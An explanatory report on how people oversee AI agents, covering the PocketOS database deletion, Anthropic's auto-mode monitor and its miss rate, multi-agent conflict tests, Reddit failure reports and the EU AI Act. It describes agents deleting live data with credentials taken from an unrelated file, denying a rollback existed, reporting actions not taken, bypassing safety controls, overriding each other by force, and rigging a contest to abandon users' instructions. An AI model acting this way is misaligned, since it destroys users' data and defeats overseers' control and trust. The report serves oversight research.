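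2. It searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job. Crane's company had created this token to manage web addresses.
3. It sent Railway the command to delete the volume. Railway's system accepted the token and carried out the command at once, without asking for confirmation.
4. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the ordinary backups in the same place, so these disappeared too.

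The deletion took nine seconds. Aquino (2026) adds in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and in the live system. Crane was at his computer at the time and learned of the problem from text messages about systems going down. He had no chance to stop the agent, although he had the authority to do so.

The agent was supposed to avoid destructive actions under both Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's project rules. One rule, which the agent quoted afterwards, prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a database. A person would have understood that deleting a database was also forbidden because it is worse, but people who write such rules cannot count on an agent to make that inference.

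The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. The most recent backup Crane could use was three months old, so he and the firms spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

The customer got all the data back, according to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, though Railway also keeps separate offsite backups for disasters. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

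Crane writes that all of Railway's tokens had full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including tokens for a single project or environment, and concedes that the process steered people towards the broadest. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But if Crane's company needed to manage web addresses for its live service, a token limited to that service might still have been able to delete its storage. Railway had no token that could only change web addresses.

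Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and contacted lawyers. Aquino quotes Francesca Rossi, who leads AI governance at IBM, as saying that only a human being can be accountable for what AI produces, but this does not settle which human. PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file, Railway had issued the token and deleted the data immediately, and Cursor had supplied an agent that broke its own rules. Nobody had been asked to approve the deletion, so there was no approver to answer for it. The rental firms did much of the emergency work, though they had chosen none of these tools.

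### An instruction to ask and a barrier that holds

In both incidents, the instruction to ask first was text that the agent read with the rest of its input. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing". A technical barrier works even if the agent ignores the instruction, because the system refuses the command, delays it or keeps a copy of the data where the agent cannot reach it.

| Barrier | At Replit | At PocketOS |
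|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for testing and live use | Would have prevented the deletion | Staging was separate, but the token in the file opened the live system too |
| Delayed deletion | Would have allowed a simple undo, if it covered individual records | Would have allowed an undo within 48 hours |
| Protected backups | A rollback existed, but the agent denied it | Offsite copies existed, but Crane did not know whether they would help |

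Railway's 48-hour delay was a good safeguard for people who deleted data by clicking a button on the website, but it did not apply when an agent sent the command directly. The delay would be safest in the storage system itself, because every deletion has to pass through it. A delay also helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane knew within minutes, but a company might not miss a deleted archive for weeks.

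Barriers suit only clear-cut actions, such as deleting a database. Instructions are still useful for actions that a system can't easily block, such as redesigning a page that the user was happy with.

A separate program that checks each command before it runs falls between the two. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's log of its own incidents includes an agent that attempted changes to a live database and another that searched through files for tokens after a login error. The company distinguishes agents that overstep what the user authorised from agents that misjudge how far an action reaches, and the PocketOS agent did both.

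The checking program sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning cannot persuade it to allow a harmful command. In tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Such a check is much better than an instruction alone, but it should not replace delayed deletion or protected backups.

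### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Such barriers protect a system from one agent's mistake, but they help less when several agents each follow instructions that conflict with the others'. Anthropic tested this situation in August 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

In each run, three copies of the same Claude model had access to one shared program, the backend of an application, written in the language Python. Each copy had instructions to rewrite it in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The run lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic repeated it 120 times for each model. It sorted the results into four groups:

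- **Force:** one agent prevented the others from continuing.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Agents of every model quickly took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and began undoing each other's work and protecting their own. The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. With Mythos 5, the most capable model tested, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or remained unsettled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

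The 98% makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some runs one of its agents won by force before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. On a live system, customers would have felt the effects in the meantime. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action faster.

A truce could also leave users without what they had asked for. In many truces the agents cleaned up and asked for a person to intervene, as an overseer would hope. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The three agents had made a decision that belonged to whoever was responsible for the application.

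Suppose three engineers each supervise one of these agents, with approval gates like HULA's. Each sees a plan to rewrite the backend in the language that engineer asked for. All three approve, because each plan is sound and matches the request, and the code may pass every test. Each plan is fine on its own, just as either order at Überlingen would have been safe on its own. Only someone who sees all three plans together can notice that they conflict.

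The automated check in Claude Code would have the same difficulty. It examines what an orchestrator hands to another agent, because the second agent would otherwise treat the orchestrator's words as the user's wishes. But here each instruction came from a user, so the check would treat the work as authorised by the user.

The company could let only one agent at a time change the running program, which would prevent the destruction even if all three engineers had approved. Neither this lock nor three separate approvals would settle which language to use, so the company would also need one person with authority over the shared program and a list of everything that agents have been told to do to it.

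A milder version of the problem arose in another Anthropic experiment, in which the agents had a common goal. Teams of up to 80 agents built a computer game in 12 hours. The 80 agents running on Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests and the 80 on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876, but few were merged, often because they conflicted with each other. The conflicts wasted work but destroyed little, because they were found before the changes entered the shared code. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their work while sharing files.

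### How closely people watch their coding agents

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default for approval before each command or file change, though users could allow some or all actions in advance. In a February 2026 Anthropic study, summarised by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users.

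Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds, in text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that some users may be changing a default they never liked. Another possible reason is that people who had bad experiences stopped using the tool long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

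Later figures are less reassuring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command or make a change, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with these requests turned off. Yet users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic concludes that approving individual commands can become habitual, and since August it has been making an automated check the default instead. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

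Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weak evidence that the check is safer, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The company also benefits when customers can leave its agents running longer. But the result counts against the assumption that having a person approve every command provides strong protection.

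### What users report when agents go wrong

Anthropic's figures count clicks. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked at what users complain about. They collected 163,487 posts from eight communities on the discussion site Reddit, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model searched them for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 types. Some of them bear directly on human oversight:

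| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

The table gives shares of complaints, not failure rates. Most of the communities discuss coding or running models at home, people post about what annoys them, and the language model missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample. Still, complaints that an agent departed from the agreed plan were more than six times as common as complaints about the plan itself (1.8%), so approving a plan is not enough. False reports can also mislead anyone who reviews only the agent's summary.

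In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people, nearly all of them frequent users of agents. Each person rated five types of failure, so each type received only 14 to 17 ratings. People tended to expect the types they considered more serious to be harder to notice. These included taking a consequential step without asking and bypassing a safety control. Only 5 of 17 people said they had experienced an agent bypassing a safety control, but this may happen without the user ever finding out.

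People who had experienced a type of failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than people who had not, and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned that most failures are easy to repair, become used to failures, or experienced only the mild and visible ones.

Their remedies are worrying in light of Replit and PocketOS. Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term response was to change the agent's instructions (36%). Those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. Changing an instruction is quicker than setting up permissions and often works, but restricting permissions is the better remedy for actions that nobody can undo. Experienced users did turn to permissions more often when the failure concerned an agent's autonomy.

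### Trust earned or attention lost?

An approval rate of 97% doesn't show whether a user trusts the agent for good reason or has stopped reading its requests. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, a careful user who refuses only those five approves 99.5%, while a distracted user who refuses 30 harmless requests and none of the dangerous ones approves 97%.

The same users who approve nearly every command reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read the plans and still judge the agent's work. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, while a command may be a line of code that looks like the 50 before it. Many rejections probably reflect a change of mind or a matter of taste, so the rejection rate does not measure how well people spot danger.

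Lost attention explains people's approval of individual dangerous commands better than trust in the agent does. In an Anthropic test with deliberately planted errors, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and they did worse the longer a session lasted. Earned trust would explain why people approve routine commands quickly, but not why they approve a clearly dangerous one.

Experienced users who let the agent run and interrupt it more often may well be supervising sensibly. Interrupting works when an agent is going in circles, the most common complaint in the Reddit posts, because the user has time to notice. Only a barrier, or a request for approval at the moment of deletion, could have saved PocketOS's database. Interrupting the agent would not have saved it, and neither would approving the plan, because the agent decided to delete the volume partway through the job.

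Users in the survey rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures. Each one takes only a few seconds, but a person who answers hundreds has less attention left for an important one. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They are more likely to do this well if the agent asks about little else and clearly states what it will delete and whether anyone can restore it.

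## The EU's duty of human oversight and whether overseers catch errors

In most of the earlier cases, companies decided how closely people would watch their agents. The European Union's AI Act will make part of that decision for them. Article 14 requires companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems in the EU to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The law assumes that a person with the right tools and training will notice when the system is wrong. Experiments give reasons to doubt this, but a company can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting known mistakes in the review queue.

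High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Agents that settle home insurance claims would probably not count as high-risk, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Most coding agents would not count either.

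### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs:

1. The provider must design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. The purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This includes risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
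3. Oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
4. The provider must supply the system in a form that gives overseers five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.
5. At least two people must verify certain biometric identifications.

Suppose a company uses a team of agents to read job applications, score them and draw up a shortlist. The five abilities could mean the following for the recruiter in charge:

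| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies | Knowing that the provider never tested it on foreign degrees, and noticing if it stops shortlisting people who have them |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Knowing that a high score can colour the reading of an application |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 80 is a rank or a predicted chance of success |
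| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Shortlisting someone the agents rejected |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halting every agent before the rejection emails go out |

Automation bias is the hardest of these to design against. A provider can add a stop button, but a warning about automation bias may do little for a recruiter reviewing the two-hundredth application of the day. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

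The two-person rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. But the EU or a member state can waive the rule by law for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate. Police and border forces are the most obvious users of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

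A second check helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each of them catches 60 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 16 (40% of 40%). If they both fall for the same lookalikes, they miss 40, as many as one person checking alone. The rule also causes more correct matches to be rejected, because either person can block one. If each wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, independently of the other, the pair will reject nearly 10%.

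### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell workers before it introduces such a system at work, and tell applicants that the system plays a part in decisions about them.

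The provider is therefore responsible for the controls, and the deployer for the people who use them. Each depends on the other. A recruiter has no stop button unless the provider builds one, and the provider cannot prevent an employer from allowing only 30 seconds per application. "Support" could include enough time to read, but neither article sets a maximum workload.

### When the duties begin

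Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

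Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for years. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside it would count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

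### How the rules fit a team of agents

Articles 14 and 26 refer to "the system" and never mention agents. The July amendments mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the technologies an inspection body may assess, but they add no oversight rules for it. If one provider sells a whole team of agents as a single product, the articles fit reasonably well.

The Act's oversight rules fit less well if an employer connects a document reader from one company to a scoring agent from another. Each provider can supply an override for its own agent, but neither has designed a way to oversee the combination. Under another article of the Act, a deployer can become a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives another system a high-risk purpose. An employer that connects several agents could therefore take on a provider's duties without intending to.

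A stop button is also harder to build for a team of agents. Reid and colleagues describe how sub-agents can keep running after someone shuts down the orchestrator that launched them. They suggest sending the shutdown signal to every sub-agent, giving each agent a time limit, and having the platform cap how many can run at once. Even when a shutdown works, stopping is not always safe, as San Francisco's ambulance crews found when robotaxis stood still in the road.

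Understanding the system is difficult because no single log contains everything the agents did. Reid and colleagues propose asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of finished jobs, including where a person could have intervened. The company would then measure how accurate the reconstructions are, how long they take and which handoffs the reviewers miss. This would be a practical test of the first ability in Article 14.

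### What happens when people oversee biased advice

Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can therefore make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

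Green proposes instead that an agency justify an algorithm before adopting it, by showing that it suits the decision and providing evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Green's evidence predates LLM agents, but requiring such a justification before deployment makes just as much sense for them.

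The European Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested oversight in a large experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. It worked like this:

1. First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, and decided how much of a loan to pay back.
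2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.
3. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.
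4. The professionals earned real money, about €4 to €6 on average, depending on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic AI, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

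Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Still, they followed the advice often enough to shift their decisions in the direction of its bias.

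The experiment does not show how well people detect mistakes, because the researchers had disclosed the bias and the generic AI was more accurate than the fair one (about 91% compared with 85%). Participants could therefore lose money by rejecting discriminatory advice. Real recruiters may be in a similar position. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

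A newer experiment at the University of Washington removed the conflict between fairness and performance. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations hinted at their race. Participants chose first without advice, then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices came to mirror the bias, even though they could have rejected it without choosing a weaker candidate.

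People do sometimes correct a machine. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, cites drivers who took over from autonomous cars in danger and British child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice. But in an experiment by the researchers who wrote it, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Explanations alone may therefore not be enough to fulfil the purpose of Article 14. The researchers' proposal for compulsory oversight tests would make up for the lack of a required detection rate.

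### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Agents may make oversight worse over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise their three-part argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* as "Oversight degrades the overseer".

The first is that the job is too much for one person. The same person has to pursue a goal, follow the agent's plan, check its tools and messages, and judge each action before approving it. The agent produces all this faster than anyone can read it, so people take shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

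Second, people lose the skills they need to step in. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because a machine that handles routine work leaves its operator out of practice for emergencies.

The third concerns training. Suppose a tired engineer approves a plan because its summary reads well. If the company trains its next model on that approval as a sign of success, the model may learn to write smoother summaries, which would be even easier to approve without thinking. The agents could also learn which failures people rarely notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it in a real product.

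The best reply is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their answer explains well why overseeing an agent is hard, but it does not show that people get worse at it the longer they do it.

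The direct evidence for that decline is thin. It includes users' own reports and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with an LLM, which is a different task from supervising an agent. The colonoscopy studies of lost skill have conflicting results. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that today's products make careful review difficult. For example, users of coding agents habitually approve nearly every command.

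Another objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that training on the approvals of inattentive people would reward agents for winning approval, whether or not their work was sound. But the objection has some merit even if agents remain imperfect, because the insurer's calculation shows that reviewing very accurate agents can do more harm than good.

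The remedies in the paper mostly change the overseer's job, such as through compulsory breaks and, as in the advice to hospitals, regular practice without AI. The person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval or have a target for the number of approvals. These measures are sensible, although Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

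### Four controls and the evidence for them

Reid and colleagues call it oversight saturation when agents produce more decisions than people can properly review. Their report for the Australian government, which is not official policy, proposes several controls. Four of them bear directly on the reviewer, and the report cites no trial of any of the four. The cases in the earlier sections provide some indirect evidence:

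| Control | How it works | Evidence from other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on review load | The company caps reviews per person for each level of risk. Above the cap, it slows or pauses agents, or adds reviewers | Vehicle operators performed worse when busy more than 70% of the time, but this does not give a safe number of reviews |
| Sorting by risk | Software handles minor, reversible actions. People see those that are irreversible, unusual or uncertain | Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping |
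| Power to stop and roll back | Reviewers can pause the work, withdraw an agent's access or undo its actions | Railway's offsite backups restored PocketOS's data, but this was one incident and not a trial |
| Seeded errors | The company plants known mistakes and counts how many reviewers catch | Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in a test |

If the insurer had limited its claims officer to reviewing 40 escalated claims a day during the flood, the agents would have had to stop at 40 or wait for more staff. Customers would have waited longer for their money, but nobody would have approved thousands of claims without reading them. To set the limit, Reid and colleagues suggest tracking the age of the queue, the time spent on each case, how often reviewers override the agents, and how many deliberately planted errors the reviewers catch.

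Of the four methods, only seeded errors directly measure whether oversight works. Airports have long tested luggage screeners in the same way, by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images. The method can measure a reviewer's performance without improving it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining, but warn that employers could misuse the results to monitor staff.

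### What 12 out of 20 means

If the insurer plants 20 wrong payments among a month's claims and the officer catches 12, the estimated detection rate is 60%. With such a small sample, chance could easily have made the result better or worse. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of roughly 39% to 78%.

If the agents make 50 errors in 1,000 claims, an officer who catches 60% of them leaves 20. At the ends of the range, 39% and 78%, the officer would leave about 31 or 11. If the officer catches 60% of errors but also wrongly changes 2% of correct claims, review lowers the error rate only when the agents are wrong in more than 3.2% of claims. That threshold rises to 4.9% if the officer catches 39% of errors, and falls to 2.5% at 78%. If the agents are wrong in 4% of claims, the insurer therefore cannot be sure whether review makes the results better or worse.

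More seeded errors narrow the range:

| Seeded errors | Caught | Estimated rate | 95% range | Review time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 39–78% | 1 hour |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50–69% | 5 hours |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 55–65% | 20 hours |

The insurer could reach 100 by combining five months of results, but this would hide any decline during those months. If the officer caught 12 of 20 in one month and 8 of 20 in the next, the drop could easily be due to chance. A larger company could combine results from several officers who do the same work.

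The planted mistakes also have to resemble real ones, because an officer who spots a crude fake may still miss a subtle misreading of the policy. The company can't plant types of error that nobody has thought of, so Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying old cases. Experts first take plenty of time to work out the right answers, and the company then checks how many of the same errors reviewers catch at their normal pace. The insurer should also include some claims it knows are correct, to see how often the officer introduces an error. It also needs a way to block any planted payment that the officer approves.

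### The Uber test driver and the moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to an overseer after an accident. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the system and the company behind it, even if they had little control over what happened.

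On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's only test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary but had been looking at a phone.

The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. It identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for a second because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo, the manufacturer, had built into the car.

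The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one some months before the crash.

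In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year, pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. In the Skyguide case, by contrast, people responsible for the controller's working conditions were convicted.

Vasquez was partly at fault, since looking at a phone was a serious failure in a job that consisted of watching the road. But the company had chosen the software, disabled the other brakes and removed the second person. It relied on her to make up for these decisions, and only she faced criminal punishment.

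Green warns that oversight policies can shift blame in the same way, onto the staff who operate an algorithm. The AI Act offers some protection, because Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the overseer. A recruiter who approves a discriminatory shortlist could point out that the employer had allowed 30 seconds per application. Results from tests with planted errors would make that defence much stronger. If every recruiter working at that pace missed about 40% of the planted errors, the employer would know that the pace was the problem and that disciplining one recruiter would not solve it.
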